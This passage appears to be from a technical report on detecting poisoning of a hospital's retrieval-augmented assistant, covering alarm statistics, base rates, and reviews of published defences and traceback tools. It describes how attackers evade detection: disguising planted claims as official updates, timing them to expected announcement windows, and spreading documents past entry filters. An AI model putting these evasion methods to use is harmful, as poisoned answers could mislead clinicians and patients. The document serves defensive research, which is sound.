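$$\frac{0.05}{200}=0.00025.$$

The three-of-five rule fails this test because its false-alarm probability is 0.00116, while the four-of-five rule passes with 0.00003. The correction works even when the questions' errors are related, but it can be stricter than necessary. If the check runs daily, a limit of 5% per run still allows false alarms on about 18 days a year.

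The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported changes that are false. A common way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The monitor calculates for each question a p-value, the probability of at least that many differences if only noise were at work, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most

$$\frac{k}{200}\times 0.05$$

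and issues alerts for the first $k$ questions. Suppose only one question shows three differences out of five. Its p-value of 0.00116 exceeds the limit of 0.00025, so there is no alert. If five questions each show three differences on the same day, the limit for $k=5$ is 0.00125 and all five trigger alerts. This helps against a broad campaign that changes many answers at once. An attack on one drug dose gets no such help, and a model update that disturbs many questions together can trigger a whole group of alerts.

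Both corrections apply to a single run, but the monitor runs every day. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) points out that if the operator stops at a false alarm, all the reported changes are false at that moment, even if false alarms are rare. Some methods can control the false discovery rate over unlimited time, but Halme and Koivunen explain that this requires keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm small, however long the monitor runs. The thresholds in some of these methods keep rising, so they can take very long to detect an attack that starts late.

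A yearly budget for false alarms is more practical. To allow one a year across 200 questions run daily, each question should average at least 73,000 runs between false alarms. By the $e^b$ guarantee, a threshold of $\log 73{,}000$, or about 11.2, is enough. With single queries, the average detection delay would be about six runs.

### What share of alerts are attacks

Even a monitor with few noise alerts will mostly report events that are not attacks. Let $A$ be the expected number of alerts a year caused by attacks, $U$ the number caused by legitimate updates and $F$ the number caused by noise. If each alert has one cause, the total is $A+U+F$, so the share that are attacks is

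$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{A}{A+U+F}.$$

Suppose attacks cause one alert every five years, so $A=0.2$, and legitimate updates cause 100 a year. With 85 noise alerts from the three-of-five rule, the share is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+100+85}=\frac{0.2}{185.2}\approx\frac{1}{926}.$$

The hospital would investigate 926 alerts over five years to find one attack. The values of $A$ and $U$ are invented, and $A$ is especially uncertain because it depends on how often anyone attacks the system and on whether the monitor covers the target. About 1 in 94 alerts would come from an attack if $A=2$, and about 1 in 9,250 if $A=0.02$.

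Ignoring how rare an event is when interpreting a positive test is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson's formula for the chance that an alarm signals an intrusion is

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)},$$

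where $I$ means an intrusion and $A$ here means an alarm. Multiplying the top and bottom by the number of events in a year turns the probabilities into expected numbers of alerts, which gives the hospital's formula with all harmless alerts in one group.

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real.

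Staff may learn to ignore the alarms. Axelsson expected this to happen even when they had time to investigate every one. The hospital's staff would have time, since 185 alerts a year, or about one every two days, would take 46 hours at 15 minutes each. But an investigator who has closed hundreds of harmless alerts may not look closely at a real one. When Axelsson wrote, no experiments had tested this in intrusion detection. The evidence came from studies in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

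Axelsson concluded that one should judge a false alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. For the hospital, a noise rate of only 0.116% per check produces 425 noise alerts for every attack alert. More than 20 years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that Axelsson's warning still applied and that it was still unclear what counts as a low rate. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which introduces a poisoning detector for RAG called TRACE, acknowledges that false alerts will outnumber true ones when attacks are rare, unless the false-positive rate is extremely low.

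Even with a stricter alarm rule, attacks cause only a small share of alerts. Reducing noise alerts from 85 to 2 raises that share only to 1 in 511, and removing all noise raises it to 1 in 501. The 100 legitimate updates then make up nearly all the alerts, and no threshold can remove them, because those answers really have changed. Matching alerts against records of approved changes can reduce the number that need a full investigation.

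The monitor can still be useful despite the low share of alerts caused by attacks. Reviewing an alert caused by a legitimate update is partly useful, since somebody has to approve a new baseline anyway. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, finding one attack takes about 230 hours of work over five years. That could be worthwhile for a question where a false answer might kill a patient, but not for one about canteen opening hours.

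### Published false-positive rates of RAG defences

There is no trial of an answer monitor to draw on, so the nearest evidence on false-positive rates comes from filters on retrieved passages, some of which make the system decline to answer instead of removing a passage. Their rates cannot be carried over to an answer monitor, because a filter's rate is the share of clean passages or clean queries it flags, while a monitor's rate is the share of unchanged questions that trigger an alert. But filters face the same problem of choosing a threshold, and the published record on this is poor.

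Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would actually use. They then ran ten defences on four corpora, containing general, medical, financial and legal texts. Averaged over the four, false-positive rates ranged from 0.3% to 42%. These are some of the results:

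| Filter | What it looks for | Intended rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text a language model finds unlikely | 1% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | Uneven predictability, or unusual similarity to the question | 10% | 9.8% |
| DRS | Vectors unlike those of clean documents | 1% | 10.3% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | None given | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | None given | 24.4% |
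| Consistency check | Passages that contradict one another | None given | 42.0% |

The averages hide large differences between corpora. TrustRAG's first stage removed 1.4% of clean documents from the medical results and 66.5% from the financial ones. The perplexity filter rarely removed clean documents, but it missed every poisoned one in the general and financial corpora. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented most of the filters and used only 40 test queries for each combination of corpus and attack, so their figures may not match those of the original software.

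Calibration can easily go wrong, as it did with DRS in an earlier draft of the paper. That draft set the filter's threshold using 199 clean documents, fewer than the 384 numbers in each document's vector. The filter was supposed to flag 1% of clean documents but flagged 94.5% of those in the medical test. With enough calibration documents, the figure fell to 3.5%.

A detector can also rank documents well but have its threshold in the wrong place. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that missed none of the poisoned medical documents in its original test. When they padded those documents to a normal length with shuffled words, it missed 98.6% at the same threshold. With a threshold that removed 5% of clean documents, it would have missed only 32.1%. Operators testing an answer monitor should therefore record both missed attacks and noise alerts under the exact alarm rule they will use.

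Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, calibrated their detectors more carefully. They used 500 clean queries to set each threshold so that it would flag about 1% of clean queries, then checked it on 200 others. On HotpotQA, a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the fetched passages flagged one or two of those 200 (0.5% to 1.0%), depending on how the researchers computed the scores. That is close to the target, but with a sample this small, two flagged queries would be compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%.

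The same threshold gave very different results against different attacks. The table shows how many successful attacks the detector caught when the researchers planted an average of one or five poisoned passages per question.

| Questions | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

With five poisoned passages, all five retrieved passages on HotpotQA came from the attacker, so the detector had no genuine text to compare them with. Loosening the threshold barely helped. Even at an intended false-positive rate of 20%, none of the six detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested caught more than 4 of the 96.

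An answer monitor should not fail in this way, because more poison in the context usually makes a false answer more likely. But its calibration has the same gap. Running the monitor on a clean corpus can confirm the 5% noise rate, but it can't show whether poison would change 80% of answers or 30%. The operator can fill that gap with the planting test suggested earlier for choosing questions, by trying several kinds of attack and counting how often each alarm rule catches them.

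## Why a real policy update looks like an attack

In the hospital example, legitimate updates cause about 100 alerts a year and attacks cause one every five years. Somebody has to work out what caused each alert, and this would take much less time if they could tell from the changed answers.

A real policy update can change answers abruptly, so it can look like an attack under the rule of thumb in joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partners. Under that rule, gradual changes suggest natural drift, and abrupt ones suggest an attacker, who often wants a large effect quickly.

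The rule makes sense for a model that learned from old data and slowly loses accuracy as the world changes, but it fails for a monitor's questions because their correct answers also change suddenly. When the hospital's pharmacy committee votes to lower the paracetamol limit from 4 g to 3 g, somebody uploads the new guidance and the next run returns 3 g. Laws and prices change in the same way. The guidance's own list of causes of drift includes sudden ones, such as a data source switching from miles to kilometers. It also includes a merger that changes how staff use data, which an AI system might mistake for a security threat.

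### The indistinguishability argument

Let $D$ stand for everything the monitor records about the answers to a question: the old answer, the new one, how suddenly it changed, and how many wordings and runs show the change. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an attack caused the change rather than an update:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid D)}{P(\text{update}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{update})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{attack})}{P(D\mid\text{update})}.$$

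The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often attacks and updates produce this pattern of answers. Suppose the paracetamol answer changes from 4 g to 3 g overnight, in every wording, and stays there. If an attack and an update are equally likely to produce that pattern, the ratio is 1, and the odds of an attack are the same as before anyone read the answer. For the hospital, those odds are 0.2 to 100, or 1 to 500.

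A cleverer rule for reading the answers cannot get around this. If a rule labels pattern $D$ an attack with probability $f(D)$, it catches attacks and flags updates at these rates:

$$\sum_D f(D)\,P(D\mid\text{attack})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_D f(D)\,P(D\mid\text{update}).$$

If attacks and updates produce every pattern of answers equally often, any rule based on those patterns flags the same share of both. A rule that catches 90% of attacks then also flags 90 of the year's 100 updates, and picking 90% of the alerts at random would work just as well. Asking the question fifty times instead of five makes it more certain that the answer has changed, but it doesn't help distinguish an attack from an update, because both change all fifty answers.

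The rule about abrupt changes adds very little. If all attacks and 98% of policy updates are abrupt, the likelihood ratio for an abrupt change is 1.02, which raises the odds of an attack from 1:500 to about 1:490.

Some answers are much more likely to come from an attack than from an update, so the argument, which depends on the two looking alike, does not apply to them. No health authority could plausibly set the maximum daily dose of paracetamol at 8 g. Suppose one attack in five on this question would produce such an answer, while only one official update in 10,000 would, through a typing error. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 / 0.0001 = 2,000, which raises the odds of an attack from 1:500 to 4:1. These figures are invented, but the ratio would be large under any reasonable ones. It makes sense to store with each baseline the range of answers that an authority could plausibly issue. An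 answer outside that range needs urgent attention whatever its cause, because a wrong dose is as dangerous when mistyped as when planted.

This protects some questions better than others. An attacker who wants nurses to give a healthy adult an overdose has to choose a figure above anything in the official guidance, which makes the attack easy to recognise. But if the hospital has lowered its own limit to 3 g, an attacker can change it back to 4 g and stay within the plausible range. For questions about money, all the answers near the true one are often plausible.

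### A tax deduction that changed in July

The standard deduction is a fixed amount that American taxpayers can subtract from their income before calculating their tax. In October 2024, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) set the 2025 deduction for single filers at $15,000, as Axios' *IRS releases new tax brackets, increases tax deductions* (2025) reports. A law dated July 4, 2025, then raised the deduction for that same year to $15,750, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* page.

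The first version of RAGShield includes a malicious change to the same figure, from $15,000 to $15,500. A monitor that asked about the deduction would have seen an abrupt increase in both cases. The real increase was 5% and the false one 3.3%, so a rule that treats larger changes as more suspicious would have ranked the real one higher. A rule that tolerated differences of up to 4% would have flagged the legal change and missed the attack. Naming the year in the question would not have helped, because the law changed the answer for 2025 itself.

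In the later version, Patil added a tracker that compares each change with a calendar of official updates. For tax figures, the calendar expects announcements in October or November that take effect on January 1. The tracker flags a change outside the expected window for a person to review and lets one inside the window pass. It would have treated the real and false increases identically:

| Change to the deduction | Size | If it appeared in July | If it appeared in November |
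|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 to $15,750, the real law | 5.0% | Flagged | Passed |
| $15,000 to $15,500, the attack | 3.3% | Flagged | Passed |

Patil reports that the tracker was right in all eight tests, but eight successes are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. A calendar of annual announcements does not cover a law that Congress passes in the summer.

The calendar is still useful because the date of a change provides evidence that the answer itself does not. Suppose 95% of official changes to a figure arrive in the two expected months, while attacks are spread evenly over the year. A change outside those months is then about 17 times as likely under an attack as under an official update, so if the odds of an attack were 1:500, they rise to 1:30. A change within those months lowers them to about 1:2,850. But an attacker who knows the calendar can plant a false figure in November,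 when reviewers expect a new one.

RAGShield's comparison with other documents would have caught the false $15,500 even in November, as long as the other documents still listed $15,000. It would have flagged the real $15,750 in July for the same reason. When RAGShield finds a suspicious figure in a retrieved passage, it substitutes a trusted passage with the figure most sources give. After the law passed, it would therefore have kept showing taxpayers the outdated $15,000 until somebody updated its records.

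Such records easily become outdated. In April 2026, nine months after the law, Patil's own answer key still listed $15,000 as the correct deduction. The supposedly malicious $15,500 was closer to the true figure. An operator who had copied the key as a baseline would have received an alert when the system started giving the right answer.

### An official change that experts dispute

The tax case has a clear answer because Congress sets the deduction. A health agency can change its website, but doing so does not settle what is medically true.

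Until November 2025, the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, stated that vaccines do not cause autism. A saved copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* has the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism". It says that studies have shown no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism, and that no vaccine ingredient has been linked to autism.

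On November 19, 2025, the CDC replaced this text. The new page said that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also said health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Koda reported for CNN that the change came at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist. Kennedy's department justified the change as a move to "gold standard, evidence-based science".

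AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), a joint statement published a week later, called the new claim false. It cited nearly three decades of research that found no causal link, including dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people. Scientists interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* questioned the revised site's credibility.

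The evidence strongly favours the old answer. No set of studies can rule out every conceivable effect, so the CDC's new standard would make it impossible to say that any medicine does not cause a given condition. The department has also produced no new evidence of a link, and *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Kennedy's research had yet to find any. By July 2026 the CDC had revised the page again, but it still said that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026).

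If a hospital assistant had used this page, its answer when the monitor asked whether vaccines cause autism might have changed overnight from "no" to "studies have not ruled it out". An investigator would have found that the CDC itself had put the new text on its website. The update was legitimate in the sense that the CDC was entitled to edit the page, but approving the new answer as the baseline would have meant giving parents misleading information.

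The answer might also have varied from run to run. The November revision kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk leading to a footnote that explained it remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator. The retriever could have fetched the heading without the footnote on one run and the new text without the heading on another. A monitor might have recorded this variation as noise, although it was caused by a page that contradicted itself.

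The operator therefore has to decide separately whether a change is official and whether the new answer is right. For a disputed medical question, the baseline should list more than one authority, and when they disagree, the hospital's clinicians should decide what the assistant says. If the clinicians reject the new text, the operator has to remove the page from the corpus or give the assistant other instructions. Otherwise users will keep receiving the rejected answer, and the monitor will keep raising the same alert.

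### False claims presented as updates

Attackers can deliberately disguise a false claim as an update. Kumar and Sahaym note that several published attacks present the false answer as a correction or as newer information, some with timestamps and signs of authority. The attack in *ToxicRAG* likewise describes the true answer as something experts used to believe.

This works because a good RAG system should prioritize newer information. When the pharmacy committee lowers the limit to 3 g, the hospital wants its assistant to follow the new guidance even if older leaflets still list 4 g. If the operator instructed the model to ignore documents that contradict established knowledge, the assistant would resist many attacks but also give outdated doses.

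A genuine notice of a rule change and a false one can both contain a date, a reason for the change and the name of a regulator, so an investigator should give no weight to a document's own statement that it replaces an earlier rule. The investigator has to confirm the change with the regulator and check where the document came from.

### Evidence from uploads and from demand

Filters that check documents as they enter the corpus face a similar problem. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) studied an attack that uses ten ordinary-looking documents about one target question. The filter rejects any document that would appear in the results for too many different questions. It admitted all ten because each was relevant to only one question. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, the ten filled every retrieved slot, and a 7-billion-parameter language model repeated the planted claim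 for 88% of the target questions, compared with none when the planted documents were absent.

Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier to recognise such attacks as documents were uploaded, using thousands of examples and a wide range of measurements, including how similar the documents in a batch were to one another and how close they lay to a set of test questions. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from ordinary batches, even ones on niche subjects. But it did no better than chance when the legitimate batches occupied the same sparsely covered regions of the vector space as the attacks.

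The classifier, set to flag 1% of a stream of legitimate uploads that included some of these similar batches, caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the similar batches. The likelihood ratio is 4.2 divided by 3.8, or about 1.1. In the hospital's case, a flag alone would move the odds of an attack from 1:500 to about 1:450.

Pathak and Sharma also prove a general limit. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the distribution of batches that attackers upload and $\mathcal{B}$ the distribution of legitimate ones, any test that uses only the documents' vectors and the test questions satisfies

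$$\text{share of attacks caught}-\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{B}).$$

The total variation distance, TV, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0, the test can only catch attacks as often as it flags legitimate uploads, as in the argument about answers. The same inequality applies to the 8 g example. If the other four fifths of attacks look exactly like updates, TV is about 0.2, so no test of the answers can have a detection rate more than about 20 percentage points above the rate at which it flags updates.

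The paper's abstract claims that no defence at entry can stop this attack, but the proof does not cover a filter that reads the text, compares its figures with an official source or checks who uploaded it. Pathak and Sharma also created the similar legitimate uploads artificially, by taking groups of real documents on one topic and placing their vectors where an attack's would have to be. The practical importance of the result therefore depends on how often real uploads fall in such places.

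The second detector works after retrieval, when users' questions are available. It looks for a group of recently added documents that dominates the results for one question but appears in the results for few others. Legitimate new documents on a topic usually answer many users' questions, whereas the planted ones appeared almost only for their target question. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%.

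Those rates give a likelihood ratio of 100. If they held for the hospital's alerts, a flag would raise the odds of an attack from 1:500 to 1:5. The flagged alerts would still include five updates for every attack, but investigators would know which alerts to examine first.

The hospital should expect less than this because Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the signal weakens when many people already ask the target question, and nurses probably ask about paracetamol every day. The signal also weakens if the attacker adds documents slowly or sends fake questions to create demand. A genuine new page about a rarely used drug could look like an attack because almost nobody has asked about it yet. The operator should leave the monitor's own queries out of the count, since asking several wordings of the same question every day could make a planted document look popular.

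### Weighing the previous answer against new evidence

Another approach is to design the RAG system to keep its previous answer until enough evidence contradicts it. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a defence of this kind.

RADAR first has a language model write a short answer from each retrieved passage separately. An entailment model then scores how far these answers support or contradict one another. RADAR treats its previous answer as one more piece of evidence and updates its belief in that answer with the formula

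$$S=\frac{\pi L}{\pi L+(1-\pi)(1-L)}.$$

Here $\pi$ measures how well the previous answer agreed with the passages retrieved last time, and $L$ how well it agrees with the new ones. Suppose the previous answer was 4 g and $\pi$ is 0.8. If nine of ten new passages fully support 4 g and one does not support it at all, $L$ is 0.9 and the belief rises to 0.97. If only one of the ten supports it, $L$ is 0.1 and the belief falls to 0.31. RADAR calculates a second score from contradictions in the same way. It then uses these scores to divide all the answers, including the previous one, into a reliable group and an unreliable group, and avoids separating answers that agree. The language model writes the final answer from the reliable group.

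Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions whose correct answers change over time, using web pages retrieved on different dates. When they placed a poisoned document at the top of 50 search results, the attack succeeded 53.2% of the time against an undefended system and 17.5% against RADAR. Accuracy was 25.7% without a defence and 63.6% with RADAR. AstuteRAG, another defence that also draws on what the model learned in training, had a slightly lower attack success rate of 16.6%, but its accuracy was only 47.9%.

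RADAR's memory did not stop it from accepting new answers in general. Without an attack, it was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the undefended system. InstructRAG, a simpler method that has the model explain how the passages support its answer, reached 83.1% under the same conditions when it also received the previous answer. When the top result contained malicious instructions, InstructRAG's accuracy fell to 57.4%, while RADAR's was 63.6%. The hospital would have to decide whether accuracy matters more in normal use or during an attack.

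These averages do not show how often RADAR rejects a genuine change, and Kumar and Sahaym's survey lists RADAR's evaluation among those that report no false-positive rate. Judging by the formula, such errors would occur when old documents outnumber new ones. On the day the pharmacy committee lowers the limit to 3 g, the corpus may contain one new document with the 3 g limit and nine old leaflets with the 4 g limit. A planted document with a 3 g limit would produce the same balance of evidence. RADAR gives more weight to higher-ranked passages, but unless the ranking favours the committee's document, it would probably keep answering 4 g in both cases, resisting the attack but also rejecting the committee's change.

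The hospital can avoid this error by removing or correcting the old leaflets when it adds the new guidance, so that the retrieved passages agree on 3 g. The monitor will still raise an alert, because the answer has changed.

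## Finding the cause of an alert

After an alert, the investigator has to find out what changed the answer and whether anyone was entitled to change it. Experiments on the system can show the cause, but the investigator needs evidence from outside the system to decide whether the change was legitimate.

Suppose the paracetamol answer went from 4 g to 6 g over a weekend. In that time, hospital staff uploaded 40 documents and the language model's supplier released a new version. Either event could be the cause.

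### Replaying the question

The monitor has stored the passages behind both the approved answer and the new one, so the investigator can skip the search step and give each set of passages to each version of the model. In the table below, "old" refers to the baseline, "new" refers to the run that triggered the alert, and "model" includes the prompt and settings.

| Old documents, old model | New documents, old model | Old documents, new model | New documents, new model | Likely cause |
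|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 g | 6 g | 4 g | 6 g | The documents |
| 4 g | 4 g | 6 g | 6 g | The model |
| 4 g | 4 g | 4 g | 6 g | Both, acting together |
| 4 g | 6 g | 6 g | 6 g | Either one alone |
| 4 g | 4 g | 4 g | 4 g | Noise in the original run |
| 6 g | Any | Any | Any | Something the baseline does not record |

If 6 g appears only when the new model reads the new documents, the new model is probably following a passage that the old one ignored. If the old model now also answers 6 g with the old documents, the provider may have changed that model without announcing it.

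Even if the replay points to the model as the cause, the investigator should read the old documents, which may include a planted passage that the old model ignored. The replay also works if an attacker has since deleted the planted document, because it uses the stored copies.

Each combination needs several attempts, since a single answer may be noise. Five attempts per combination are enough when the cause changes most answers, and the 20 queries cost less than a cent in total at Korn's estimate for a plain design. If a planted passage changes only 30% of answers, there is only a 16% chance that three or more of the five will change. With 20 attempts per combination, the investigator can look for four or more changed answers. The chance of seeing that many is 89% with such a passage and less than 2% with 5% noise alone.

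If the provider has retired the old model, the investigator can still give the old documents to the new model. If the answer returns to 4 g, the new documents are necessary for the change, although the new model may be necessary too. If it stays at 6 g, the new model is enough to cause the change.

When the replay points to the documents, the investigator compares the two lists of passages. A passage may be new to the corpus, or its hash may show that somebody has edited it. It may also have been in the corpus for months without being fetched, which suggests a change to the index or the embedding model. The investigator should also look for missing passages, because an attacker can change an answer by deleting the genuine guidance. To test for this, the investigator can put each missing passage back and ask the question again.

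### Finding the passage that carries the change

The simplest test removes one of the new passages, asks the question again, and repeats this for each passage in turn. If $O$ is the new answer, the score for passage $T_i$ is

$$s_i = p(O \mid \text{all passages}) - p(O \mid \text{all passages except } T_i).$$

An operator who cannot see the model's probabilities can estimate them by asking several times and counting how often 6 g comes back.

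This test fails when two passages each support the new answer. If an attacker has planted two documents that both give 6 g, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both get a score near zero. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness and two alternatives. One gives the model each passage alone and checks whether that passage is enough to produce the answer. This fails when the answer depends on two passages together, for example when one document says "Table B now applies" and another contains a Table B with a limit of 6 g.

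The other alternative is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It considers every order in which the passages could be added to the prompt and averages how much each passage raises the probability of the answer when it is added. In an idealised case where the answer is always either 4 g or 6 g, the three methods give these scores:

| What produces 6 g | Removing one passage | One passage alone | Shapley value |
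|---|---|---|---|
| A single planted passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two planted passages | 0 for each | 1 for each | ½ for each |
| Two planted passages, both needed | 1 for each | 0 for each | ½ for each |

An exact Shapley value requires testing every possible subset of the passages. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, which cost about a third of a dollar to test if the investigator asks the question once for each subset. For hundreds of passages, testing every subset is impossible. TracLLM speeds up the search by scoring groups of passages, keeping the groups that contribute most, splitting them in half and repeating until single passages remain. It identified 89% of the texts that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted for the Natural Questions dataset.

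Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that real reports, financial filings and papers often repeat facts. They tested four models on questions whose answer appeared in more than one place. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid one source, but not when they hid every known copy. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model. Even with every known copy hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 53% correctly, perhaps from memory or from copies the researchers had missed.

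There are only ten passages, so the investigator should read them all, then remove every passage that gives 6 g and ask the question again. If the answer returns to 4 g, at least one of the removed passages was responsible. Yuan and colleagues point out that no removal test can show which of two matching passages the model used. That hardly matters here, because the investigator has to check where both came from.

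Removing a passage cannot show whether it is false. If the pharmacy committee had lowered the limit to 3 g, removing its new guidance would also change the answer back to 4 g.

### Tools that trace poisoned text

Planted documents may also rank just below the ten that the retriever fetched. If the operator deletes only the planted documents among those ten, others move up and the false answer can return. Researchers have built tools that search further down the ranking.

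*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics. Given a question and a wrong answer, it fetches the top passages and uses a language model to classify whether each one is meant to induce that answer. It sets aside the flagged passages, fetches replacements and checks those too, until it has a full set of unflagged passages. In tests with three attacks on three datasets, it missed at most 3.2% of poisoned passages and flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones.

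Some of the same researchers then built RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested against more attacks. It works in three steps:

1. **Set the scope.** It moves down the ranked list in batches, giving the model one batch at a time. It stops when half of the batches it has tried fail to reproduce the wrong answer.
2. **Score each passage.** It averages three measures: the passage's similarity to the question, how well the passage helps a small model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer.
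3. **Divide the passages.** A clustering method splits them into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

Across nine attacks and five datasets, it missed less than 1% of poisoned passages and flagged at most 3% of clean ones. In the same study, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned passages on two of the datasets when the attack aimed to make the system refuse to answer, because instructions in those passages misled the judging model.

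These low error rates apply only when the answer is already known to be wrong, because both tools assume that a user has honestly reported it as wrong. An alert shows only that the answer has changed. RAGForensics instructs its judging model to ignore whether the answer is correct, so if an investigator ran it after the committee lowered the limit to 3 g, it would probably flag the committee's own guidance. RAGOrigin would also flag some passages, because it always divides them into two groups and labels one poisoned.

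To check for errors that no attack caused, RAGForensics removes the flagged passages and asks the question again. If the wrong answer remains, it attributes the error to the model. After a genuine update, however, removing the passages would return the answer to 4 g, and the check would wrongly point to an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related danger for RAGOrigin. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get legitimate documents deleted, so they recommend that a person verify the result.

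RAGOrigin checks for model errors by giving the model the question without any documents. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training. This check correctly identified 97% of errors that arose without poisoning. But if the hospital's limit is 3 g and an attacker changes it back to the usual 4 g, the model may well answer 4 g even without the documents. The check would then attribute the error to training and miss the attack.

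TRACE, the detector introduced in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, does not need a known wrong answer. For each token in the retrieved passages, it calculates how much a small change to the token's vector would change the probability that the model begins its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It raises an alert if the same influential words recur in several passages and pass a second check of the same kind. This requires access to the model's internals, which rented models rarely provide.

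| Tool | What it needs | Poison missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Question and known wrong answer | Up to 3.2% of passages | Up to 2.7% of passages |
| RAGOrigin | Question and known wrong answer | Under 1% of passages | Up to 3% of passages |
| TRACE, balanced setting | Question, retrieved passages and model internals | 12% of questions | 13% of questions |

TRACE's false-positive rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the same answer. A properly updated corpus fits this description, because the old leaflets are gone and all the remaining documents give 3 g. Since TRACE catches 88% of attacks and flags 39% of such cases, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would raise the odds of an attack from 1:500 to about 1:220. TRACE is also not designed to catch a single planted document.

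An investigator should therefore use RAGForensics or RAGOrigin only after confirming that the new answer is false. The tools are then valuable for finding the remaining poisoned texts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, deleting the texts RAGOrigin flagged cut every attack's success rate to 1% or less.

### Matching the change to a record

A hospital can check whether anyone planned the change. When the pharmacy committee lowers the limit, it can file a change record with the document, the old and new values, the approver and the date. An investigator who finds a record of a change from 4 g to 3 g can close the alert much faster than one who has only the answer.

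Security teams already use such records. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* is a detection rule for corpora on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. Every five minutes, the rule searches activity logs for accounts that have added or deleted documents or changed the corpus's data source. It issues an alert the first time an account does so within a set period. Following the accompanying guide, analysts identify the account and its network address and confirm that the data comes from storage the organisation owns. They also check the activity against change tickets and the accounts that normally run automated updates, to rule out planned maintenance.

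The rule can't detect documents being added or deleted directly unless the operator turns on logging for those changes, which Amazon leaves off by default. Elastic describes direct changes as the main route for poisoning. The rule also flags accounts that are new to this activity, so it may miss an employee who edits the corpus every week.

A record should match the new value as well as the date. If a ticket says only "update dosing guidance", an attacker's change from 3 g to 6 g in the same upload would appear to be authorized. If the ticket gives the expected answer, software can compare it with the monitor's new answer and send any mismatch to an investigator.

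Good records greatly reduce the number of unexplained alerts. In the hospital example, attacks cause 0.2 alerts a year, legitimate updates 100 and noise 85, so 1 alert in 926 comes from an attack. If records explain 95% of the updates, five unexplained ones remain, and the share of the remaining alerts that come from an attack is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+5+85}=\frac{0.2}{90.2}=\frac{1}{451}.$$

Noise then accounts for most of the remaining alerts. The four-of-five alarm rule reduces it to 2.2 a year, which gives

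$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+5+2.2}=\frac{0.2}{7.4}=\frac{1}{37}.$$

The hospital needs both measures, because the stricter alarm rule alone barely changes the share of alerts that come from attacks. With both, investigators face about seven unexplained alerts a year, most of them caused by updates that somebody forgot to record. The result depends on how well staff keep records. If records explained only 80% of updates, 1 unexplained alert in 112 would come from an attack.

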